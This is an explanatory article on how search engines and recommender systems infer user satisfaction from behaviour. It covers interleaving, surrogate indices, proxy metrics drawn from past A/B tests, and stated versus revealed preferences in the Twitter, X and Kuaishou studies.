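Across all eight visits, dwell time and rating correlate at 0.85, but the correlation is zero for Ana alone and for Ben alone. Ana reads slowly and rates generously, so dwell time helps distinguish her from Ben but doesn't help choose pages for either of them. Researchers can avoid being misled by the combined correlation by calculating it separately for each person, or by comparing two ratings from one person, as Liu did with pairs of queries from the same session.

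### Predicting later survey answers

A stricter test uses only behaviour from before the user sees the question, and a measure that the researchers built without looking at any answers. Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Surveys Without Questions*, ran such a test on the website of a consumer electronics company. Their software gave each shopper a new score after every click:

score = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

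Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later purchases count for less. The score therefore estimates how likely the shopper is to buy something, and how soon. The researchers take a rising score as a sign of a good experience and a falling score as a sign of a poor one.

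Some shoppers saw a pop-up that asked them to rate their experience on the site that day from 0 to 10. The answers covered only 0.7 per cent of shopping journeys. The researchers counted 6 or more as good and 4 or less as poor, then compared each answer with the change in the shopper's score over the last two clicks before the pop-up. The published figures imply that about 61 per cent of the ratings were good, so software that always guessed "good" would be right that often, which gives a baseline for comparison.

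| | Change in score | Always guessing "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 61% |
| Precision for good ratings | 69% | 61% |
| Recall for good ratings | 80% | 100% |
| F1 score for good ratings | 0.742 | 0.755 |
| Recall for poor ratings | 46% | 0% |

The score contains some information about satisfaction, since it identified nearly half of the poor ratings. But its accuracy was only about six percentage points higher than the constant guess's, and its F1 score was slightly lower.

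Sinha and colleagues also report that the share of a shopper's clicks that raised the score predicted purchases better than survey ratings did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clicks scored 0.73 and the ratings 0.51. The researchers count this in favour of their measure, but they had trained the software to predict purchases, so its success at this is no evidence about satisfaction. If satisfied shoppers are hardly more likely to buy, as the 0.51 suggests, a score built around buying is a questionable proxy for satisfaction.

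Checking how well a measure predicts survey answers also tests it only on people who answer surveys. It can't show what would happen if the company changed the site to raise its score on the measure, for example by moving the "buy" button closer to the home page.

### Making the product worse on purpose

Researchers can test a behavioural measure by deliberately worsening a product, because they then know which version should satisfy users less without having to ask. Joachims did this in 2008 with Filip Radlinski and Madhu Kurup on the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers. They worsened its ranking, for example by shuffling the top results, and showed different versions to different users. They compared the versions on eight common measures, including the number of clicks, how often people reworded their queries and how often they left without clicking. None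 of the eight reliably reflected the quality of the rankings with the traffic available.

More traffic would have reduced the noise, but some of these measures can rise or fall when results get worse. People may click less because nothing looks promising, or more because the first page they open disappoints them. In the Cornell eye-tracking study, students clicked less when the researchers reversed the order of the results, while the Bing bug made people search more.

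The effects can also take a long time to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experimentation experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It describes an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users first put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

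In another example, Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and the number of posts and other items they were shown had risen by about 0.4 per cent. After two years, they were less active than other users. Whether lower quality appeared to raise or reduce activity therefore depended on how long the test ran.

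A measure that passes a test with shuffled results responds correctly to one kind of damage. Users can easily recognise shuffled results as bad, so passing is weak evidence that the measure would detect harder cases, such as a page whose author confidently recommends the wrong washer. The test also assumes that the researchers are right that the altered version is worse, which is safe for a shuffled ranking but less safe for a subtle change.

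### Mixing two rankings in one list

The eight measures failed on arXiv.org, but interleaving gave accurate and consistent results there. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* describes the basic method, in which the search engine merges two rankings into one list, shows it to everyone, and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result.

In a common version, the rankings take turns like captains picking teams. A coin toss decides which picks first in each round, and each picks its highest result that is not yet on the list. Suppose two rankings for "kitchen tap leaking" begin like this:

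- The old ranking has a repair guide, a washer shop, a plumber's site and a forum thread.
- The new ranking has a repair video, the same repair guide, the forum thread and the washer shop.

If the new ranking wins the first toss and the old one wins the second, the user sees the following list.

| Position | Result | Ranking that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair video | New |
| 2 | Repair guide | Old |
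| 3 | Washer shop | Old |
| 4 | Forum thread | New |

If the user clicks only on the repair guide, the old ranking wins this search. Over many searches, the coin tosses give both rankings the better positions equally often, so position bias should not favour either.

Interleaving can detect differences that click counts miss because the same person, with the same need, chooses between the two rankings. In an A/B test, a person sees only one ranking and often clicks on the best result available, whichever ranking it is. Suppose people click in 50 per cent of searches with the old ranking and 51 per cent with the new one. The company would need about 39,000 searches in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With a mixed list, the new ranking might win 55 per cent of the searches that have a winner, and about 780 such searches would be enough. These figures are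 invented, but *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests.

Interleaving has spread well beyond small academic sites. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, by Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, extended the evidence to commercial search, and *Interleaved Online Testing* covers 75 experiments in online shopping. In the ten Amazon experiments, the results also correlated highly with the corresponding A/B measures. Interleaving is therefore a good substitute for those measures, but the agreement could not reveal a fault that both share, such as crediting a result for clicks that its misleading title attracted.

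Unlike an A/B test, interleaving also cannot show which ranking would bring people back next month, because each user sees both. It cannot compare changes that affect the whole page either, such as adding an AI overview.

### Checking a measure against past A/B tests

A company that has kept the results of old A/B tests can compare what the measure showed in the first week or two of each test with what eventually happened. This is the strongest check, because it shows whether changes that moved the measure also moved the outcome. In a small example, Hwang and colleagues compared predicted success with sessions per user across twelve Bing experiments. Sigerson and colleagues cite a larger example from Netflix, where decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests.

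Such checks usually use retention or revenue as the outcome, and satisfaction is much harder to use. A survey with a 2 per cent reply rate would bring in 1,000 answers from each group of 50,000 users. If about 60 per cent of people are satisfied, the confidence interval for the difference between groups would extend about four percentage points either way, which is far too wide for judging most product changes. To narrow it to half a point either way, the company would need about 74,000 answers per group, and therefore 3.7 million users per group. As a result, researchers have mostly tested behavioural measures against satisfaction with methods that provide little evidence about cause, and much less than the methods they use for business outcomes.

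Old A/B tests can also make a useless measure look good, because the estimated changes in the measure and in the outcome come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, the measure and the outcome will both be higher in that group. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to see this by reshuffling the users into random groups. No product change can then explain any difference between the groups, yet the two estimates will still rise and fall together from one fake test to the next.

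In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) illustrate the size of the problem with simulated tests. The true effects on the measure and the outcome correlate at only 0.2, but the chance errors added to them have twice the variance and correlate at 0.7. The estimated effects therefore correlate at about 0.53. In the real tests they studied, the errors of many measures correlated with those of the long-term outcome at about 0.6, so the problem could realistically arise in practice. One remedy is to split the users in each test randomly in half, then estimate the change in the measure from one half and the change in the outcome from the other. A surplus of enthusiasts in one half then cannot affect both estimates.

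The result also depends on which tests are used. Teams usually stop a test early when the results are obviously bad, so a company has less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about helpful ones. A measure that worked for past changes to notifications may fail for changes to ranking. It may also stop working once teams start optimising for it. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a company finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending a notification every seven days. More people will be active on day 7, but they may have no more reason to stay until day 60.

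The workshop's participants thought changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run, and suspected that publications exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Changes to content quality were one of the exceptions they gave. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. A company interested in satisfaction will often test changes of this kind.

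### When a proxy is a surrogate

A surrogate is a proxy whose change under an intervention reliably predicts the change in the outcome of interest. A correlation, however high, doesn't make a proxy a surrogate. Suppose that dwell time D, in seconds, and satisfaction S depend on the quality q of a page and on its clutter c:

D = 60 + 20q + 30c

S = q − c

Good pages hold people's attention, while cluttered pages slow them down. Across the existing pages, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and clutter has one of 0.2, and the two are unrelated. The variance of D is then 20² × 1 + 30² × 0.04 = 436, and that of S is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 20 × 1 − 30 × 0.04 = 18.8. The correlation follows:

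18.8 ÷ √(436 × 1.04) ≈ 0.88

An analyst who had surveyed users about these pages would be very pleased with a correlation of 0.88. On the best-fitting straight line, each extra second goes with about 0.043 (18.8 ÷ 436) more units of satisfaction. The company then tests two changes.

| Change | Effect on dwell time | Predicted effect on satisfaction | True effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
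| One more unit of quality | +20 seconds | +0.86 | +1 |
| One more unit of clutter | +30 seconds | +1.29 | −1 |

The prediction is nearly right for changes in quality but has the wrong sign for changes in clutter. The correlation was high only because clutter varied so little among the old pages that almost all of the differences in dwell time came from quality. The redesign increases clutter by five times its standard deviation among those pages. An A/B test of any size would confirm the extra 30 seconds and make the company more confident in the wrong decision. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a change raises a proxy that is correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

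*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives two conditions that rule this out. The change must affect the outcome only through the proxy, and nothing unrecorded may influence both the proxy and the outcome. If both conditions hold, knowing which version a user saw does not improve a prediction already based on the proxy. Dwell time fails this test because a 90-second visit to the cluttered version means something different from a 90-second visit to the old one.

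Recording more behaviour can help. If the company could also measure clutter, perhaps from how much people scroll back and forth, it could calculate satisfaction exactly:

S = (D − 60) ÷ 20 − 2.5c

For the redesign, this gives 30 ÷ 20 − 2.5 = −1, the true effect.

### The surrogate index

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for estimating long-term effects from short tests. They combine many short-term measures into a surrogate index, which uses past data to predict a person's long-term outcome from their behaviour and background. The estimated effect of a change is the average index in the group that received it minus the average in the control group.

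Suppose a company surveyed its users after six months. Of those who had found what they needed in their first week without repeating a search, 80 per cent were satisfied, compared with 40 per cent of those who had repeated one. The company now runs a one-week A/B test, in which 50 per cent of users avoid repeated searches under version A and 60 per cent do under version B. The index predicts that after six months, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent of version A's users will be satisfied, and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 per cent of version B's.

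*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind such an estimate:

- The test assigns users to the versions at random, or the analyst has allowed for every relevant difference between the groups.
- The version has no connection with the outcome beyond what the short-term measures and background facts already capture. This would fail if version B reduced repeated searches by making the search box harder to find.
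- People with the same behaviour and background have the same expected outcome in the old data and the new test. This could fail if the old survey covered computers and the test covers phones.

A company can ensure that the first assumption holds but can seldom verify the other two in advance, and many of the workshop's participants doubted that those two hold on their platforms. For example, people with plenty of free time use a product more this week and are also more likely to use it next year. An index built from past data would treat this week's use as the cause of next year's, and so overestimate the long-term benefit of any change that increases use this week. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the radio service Pandora, several methods that relied on observational data gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

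The index can also work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its estimates with actual revenue over 18 months and found no detectable difference once the index included more than the first month of data. The study also used the index to choose which customers to target, whereas a policy based directly on revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. But early revenue is part of 18-month revenue, so this is an easier problem than inferring satisfaction from clicks.

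For the same reason, the workshop's participants found it hard to beat the simplest option, using the short-run value of the outcome itself. They also preferred simple indices that they could explain to colleagues. An elaborate index often has a narrower confidence interval than the real outcome would, but that interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index's assumptions are false. If the outcome is satisfaction in six months, the simplest option would be to ask people how satisfied they are now, despite the problems with survey answers.

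### Choosing proxies from past experiments

Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid assumptions about how a change reaches the outcome. They assume instead that the next A/B test will resemble the company's past ones, and choose the proxy that would have predicted the outcome best in those. Their definition of proxy quality is the correlation between the estimated effect on the proxy, which the company will see, and the true effect on the outcome, which it will not:

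proxy quality = alignment ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ spread)

Alignment is the correlation, across tests, between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the chance error in one test's estimate, and spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests. A proxy can therefore be poor because its alignment is low or because its noise is large relative to its spread. The invented figures below compare two proxies in a small test and in one with 16 times as many users.

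| | Clicks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Noise ÷ spread, small test | 0.56 | 8 |
| Proxy quality, small test | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Noise ÷ spread, large test | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| Proxy quality, large test | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test, even though completed tasks are much closer to what the company wants. Completed tasks are the better guide in the large test, so no single proxy is best for every experiment.

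Tripuraneni and colleagues tried the method on 307 tests of a large recommender system. Experts had picked three proxies they believed were relevant to long-term satisfaction, and the method combined them with weights that depended on the size of each test. The researchers chose the weights using some of the tests and evaluated them on the rest. In the table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which the proxy changed significantly. The agreement score is the number of tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, rescaled.

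| | Sensitivity | Agreement score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Proxy 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Proxy 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Earlier method of combining them | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| New method | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Proxy 3 had seemed reasonable to the experts but was almost worthless. The new method scored highest on both agreement and quality, but its quality was only 0.30. Under the researchers' statistical model, a proxy of that quality moves in the same direction as the true outcome about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 60 per cent figure includes the many tests in which a change did almost nothing, whereas a company would usually act only on significant results.

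*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) studied 15 A/B tests at Netflix with 50 treatment groups. The team wanted to increase an outcome that Chou calls plays, and used clicks as a proxy. Clicks changed significantly in about 60 per cent of the groups and plays in about 25 per cent. The best rule for weighting the two measures gave less weight to clicks when groups were larger. With fewer than about two million users per group, it relied entirely on clicks. At five million, it gave clicks 52 per cent of the weight, and at 25 million about 10 per cent.

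Chou also simulated changes that had no effect on the outcome. A company that relied on the proxy alone approved too many of them, and larger tests made this worse unless the proxy was perfectly aligned with the outcome. With more users, the company detects smaller changes in clicks, including changes unrelated to plays. The cluttered redesign is an extreme case of the same error. However, plays are also behaviour, so the Netflix weights show how to use clicks to increase plays, but not whether viewers enjoyed what they played.

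### Anchoring behaviour to one clear signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a method that doesn't need a known outcome, unlike those based on past tests. It starts from a single action whose meaning seems clear, called an anchor variable. The researchers applied it to Twitter notifications that recommended a tweet. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to one they value. They used that assumption to infer what other actions suggest about whether the user valued the notification.

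Suppose, as an invented example, that users value half of all notifications, press "See less often" on 1 in every 1,000, and press it only on notifications they don't value. The rate among unvalued notifications is then 2 per 1,000. If notifications that led to a reply have a rate of only 0.2 per 1,000, then 10 per cent of them (0.2 ÷ 2) were unvalued and 90 per cent were valued.

The same calculation can mislead when applied to clicks. Suppose users press "See less often" on 1.4 in every 1,000 notifications they have clicked. If the rate for unvalued notifications is 2 per 1,000, then 1.4 ÷ 2, or 70 per cent, of the clicked notifications would appear to be unvalued, and a click would seem a bad sign. But people often open a tweet to find out whether they want it, and press the button only afterwards. If the rate for unvalued notifications rises to 4 per 1,000 after a click, then 1.4 ÷ 4,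 or 35 per cent, of the clicked notifications were unvalued and 65 per cent were valued.

Milli and colleagues encountered this problem with three days of Twitter data. The table shows the model's estimate of the chance that a user valued a notification, before and after they accounted for people opening it first.

| What the user did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
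| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The researchers set the overall chance at 50 per cent, so the order of the actions means more than the percentages. To estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value, they also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. They warn that this is a rough approach, since an algorithm designed to attract clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

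The choice of anchor needs evidence too. Milli and colleagues point out that people press "favourite" to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, as well as to show approval. They recommend asking users why they do such things. They also propose checking whether the estimates predict survey answers, and whether more people complain or leave once the company uses the estimates to choose recommendations.

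The paper reports neither of those last two checks. The researchers instead tested whether the results fit their expectations, for example that a favourite is stronger evidence of value than a click. But they had revised the model after it implied that most actions were bad signs, so independent confirmation that those actions are good signs would have to come from elsewhere, such as a survey of the people who clicked.

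## Engagement and stated preference in recommender systems

People who open a social media or video feed usually haven't said what they want, as they would by searching for "kitchen tap leaking", so the operator guesses from their past behaviour. It records how they respond to what it shows them and uses those responses to choose what to show next. Someone who watches a repair video to the end because their tap is leaking may find a dozen more plumbing videos in their feed the next day. If they watch two of those out of idle curiosity, the log will contain three views that favour recommending more plumbing videos, but no information about the videos that these displaced.

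Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. They describe the usual way to rank a feed. Software predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, then adds up the predictions with a weight for each:

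score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(watch) + …

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people's actions imply, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. A feed ranked by this formula follows revealed preferences, so it satisfies users only to the extent that they like, reply to and watch the things they would want to see.

### Two timelines for each user

After leading the study of Twitter's "See less often" button, Smitha Milli worked with Carroll and other colleagues to test whether Twitter's ranking showed people tweets they said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They ran the audit in February 2023, when Twitter's formula predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they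 could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid the page from each participant while it copied the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. This second timeline reflects the user's choice of accounts but none of Twitter's predictions. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines.

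Participants then saw all the tweets mixed together in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, which the researchers scored as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". They also rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they placed it between far left and far right and said whether it was hostile to the other side and whether it had changed how they felt about people on the left and right. The researchers collected 1,730 completed surveys, and some people took part up to four times.

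The table shows how the personalised timeline differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations of participants' average answers for the chronological timeline. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
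| Sadness the author expressed | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Anxiety the author expressed | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Happiness the author expressed | +0.02* | −0.06* |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| Sadness the reader felt | +0.09 | +0.01* |
| Anxiety the reader felt | +0.12 | 0.00* |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | −0.02* |

Tweets in the personalised timeline were also more partisan and more often hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because they assumed that a platform that tests for retention would favour pleasant content.

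The effects on what participants wanted are small. They are equivalent to moving one in 43 tweets up a step, for example from "indifferent" to "yes", and one in 15 political tweets down a step. Participants still wanted far more of the algorithm's political tweets than they rejected, with an average score of 0.47. But for political tweets, a system designed to choose for each individual did worse than showing the newest ones.

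Twitter's behavioural data had been much more favourable to personalisation. In its own A/B tests, people spent more time with the personalised timeline, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running experiment in which users with a chronological timeline saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. An analyst with only those figures would conclude that personalisation served users far better, including on politics.

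### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They kept the ten highest-rated of the roughly twenty tweets each person had scored, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were less angry, less partisan and less often hostile, and they made readers happier.

The selection based on stated preference was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore have the drawback of showing people more content they agree with, even as it makes the feed more pleasant. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, they greatly reduced such hostility without increasing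 exposure to the reader's own side. The result may also depend on the small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement formula had picked about half of them, so there may have been too few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) did not find this drawback when young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their exposure to opposing politics stayed at a similar level, although they said they wanted diverse perspectives. Their feeds also overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. This mismatch with engagement is larger than the one the Twitter audit found for tweets in general, but it is in the same direction as the audit's result for politics.

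A platform would also do worse than the simulated timeline, because it would have to predict most people's survey answers. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions and the actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2. If the relationship is linear, ranking by such predictions would improve survey scores by about a fifth as much as ranking by the answers themselves.

### When reactions return as recommendations

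The audit took a snapshot of each timeline, so it could not show how a person's reactions shaped what they saw next. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for a possible mechanism on X (formerly Twitter). They asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed.

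People had chosen accounts that broadly suited their values, but X's ranking tended to pick the posts that suited them less. People's own priorities correlated at 0.30 with how often those accounts expressed each value, but at −0.15 with the values of the posts that X was more likely to promote. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

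Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to object. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weighting, if all other actions were likes, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight (1,836 of 2,768 for every 1,000 actions).

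Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, get more such posts, and argue again. They did not test this loop experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. People can also hold a value without wanting to read about it. Someone who cares deeply about security, for example, may be tired of posts about crime.

*Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article in The Decoder, describes an experiment that altered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. Filtering out posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility improved participants' feelings towards the opposing party, and showing more of those posts worsened them. The change was about as large as the usual change in the United States over three years. A feed that alters how people feel about their opponents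 may also alter which political posts they later say they want. Survey answers would then depend partly on the ranking, as clicks do.

### Two selves and one set of actions

People can keep watching things they would rather not watch, and a log would look the same as if they wanted to watch them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this as a conflict between two selves. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

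The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

The reflective self wants an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user watches a further p ÷ (1 − p) items on average before one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Those items bring no value and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives the length and value of a visit:

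items watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In this invented example, v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items. The platform then makes its videos harder to stop watching without making them better.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
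| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Consumption doubles as the value of a visit falls from 5 to 0. In the last row, a visit would bring nine unwanted items and a net loss of 4, so the user stays away. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always gives the user a net value of zero.

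A platform could also reach eight items per visit by making videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. With p at 0 and q at 0.875, the user watches eight items and gains 8 instead of 2. The average session length is the same for both changes, so an A/B test that measured only session length could not distinguish them.

Moreishness can also benefit the user. Suppose that more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v equals 2 + p. As p increases to 0.55, the value of a visit rises from 5 to about 6.5 and the user watches slightly more. Past that point, value falls while consumption keeps growing, until the user watches more than 14 items for no net gain. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only until p reaches 0.55, and a platform cannot tell from session length alone whether it has passed that point.

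In this model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so visits provide information that minutes of use do not. This supports measures such as Bing's sessions per user. But a visit shows only that the user expects some gain, which could be 8 or barely more than zero, and it does not show even that if people open the app out of habit.

### Temptation and the alternatives

Recommending whatever the reflective self values most would not solve the problem, since the user may ignore it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025; first released in 2024) gives every item two scores for each user: enrichment, what the user gets from it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. The options always include something outside the platform, and the user picks the one with the highest weighted average of the two scores. Ratings also mix the two scores, but the model assumes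 that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it.

The invented scores below give enrichment a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Another app | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

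A recommender that follows ratings suggests the documentary, but the user opens the other app instead and gets an enrichment of 1. A recommender that follows choices suggests cat videos, which give the user 2. Suggesting the science show gives 6, because it is just tempting enough for the user to choose it over the other app. Adding cat videos to the same screen would cut that to 2, because the user would choose them, so an extra recommendation can do harm even though the user is free to ignore it. If the alternative were revising for an exam, the best policy might be to recommend something dull or nothing at all.

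To apply this, a platform would need to know which items it showed, which one the user chose, and when the user preferred to do something else. It would need ratings as well as choices, since temptation is inferred from the gap between them. It would also have to estimate how tempting people's alternatives are and find out how worthwhile they are, perhaps through short surveys. All of this is subject to the problems of survey answers, and few platforms know what people do after closing the app, such as whether they study or gamble.

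Anwar and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations. The method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks or ratings, but the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. A second test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to reconstruct which films people might have been offered and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings.

### Time spent on unwanted items

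In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) define hesitation as needing more time or information to decide whether a recommendation is interesting, and tolerance as continuing with one after initial curiosity has turned to disinterest. They asked people about these experiences in two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers, receiving 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses.

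In the first survey, 94 per cent said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or that they had wasted their time, when they spent a long time on something and then realised it did not interest them. If this kept happening, 67 per cent said they would think less of the recommendations and 70 per cent said they would eventually stop using the platform.

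These answers show that many people recognise and dislike the experience, but not how much time they lose to it. The questions about leaving were hypothetical and leading, and people often stay with products they say they would abandon. Developers may also be unusually critical of recommender systems.

Zou and colleagues looked for tolerance in user logs. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that led to no further action, such as a purchase. On Kuaishou, they counted views in which people watched less of the video than their own average. On both platforms, people who showed more tolerance were more likely to be less active the following week.

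The Taobao result may have a simpler explanation. Clicks that lead nowhere also count as activity, so an unusually busy week will contain many of them, and a quieter week will usually follow. The Kuaishou definition is also loose, because even someone who enjoyed every video would watch some for less than their average time.

The online experiments are better evidence. On a Chinese video platform in 2024, Zou and colleagues changed how the recommender learned from clicks that led to less viewing than the user's average. In two tests, the recommender counted these clicks as rejections. In two others, it counted them as weak signs of interest, with less weight the further the viewing fell below that average. Each test gave the new version to 80,000 users for seven days.

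| | Rejection, test 1 | Rejection, test 2 | Weak interest, test 1 | Weak interest, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users returning the next day | +0.67% | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.58% |
| Time spent | −1.18% | −1.28% | +0.03% | −1.77% |

More people came back, although in three of the four tests they spent less time on the platform. The daily figures for returning users ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 per cent, so any single average could be due to chance, but 21 of the 28 were positive. The two-selves model predicts this pattern when a platform removes unwanted items. The pattern could also have other causes, and the researchers did not ask these viewers whether they were more satisfied.

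### What platforms gained from other signals

Platforms have for years used other information to correct engagement signals. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking purely by clicks and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms at the workshop were predicting users' answers to questions about individual posts. Several had found that at least one of these predictions correlated with long-term retention, though other predictions did not, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of such a link. Kuaishou's 2026 experiment has since provided some evidence. Training on survey answers raised both watch time and reported satisfaction, but the experiment lasted only a week.

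Negative feedback can be valuable even when it is scarce. On Facebook, people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. But when the company predicted dislikes from signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, and added those predictions to its ranking, its measure of posts "worth your time" rose by 3.3 per cent and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

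Survey results depend heavily on which question users are asked. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and several experts said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agree with their existing quality scores, and former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" for this reason. When a question is chosen this way, its agreement with the quality score is not independent evidence for either.

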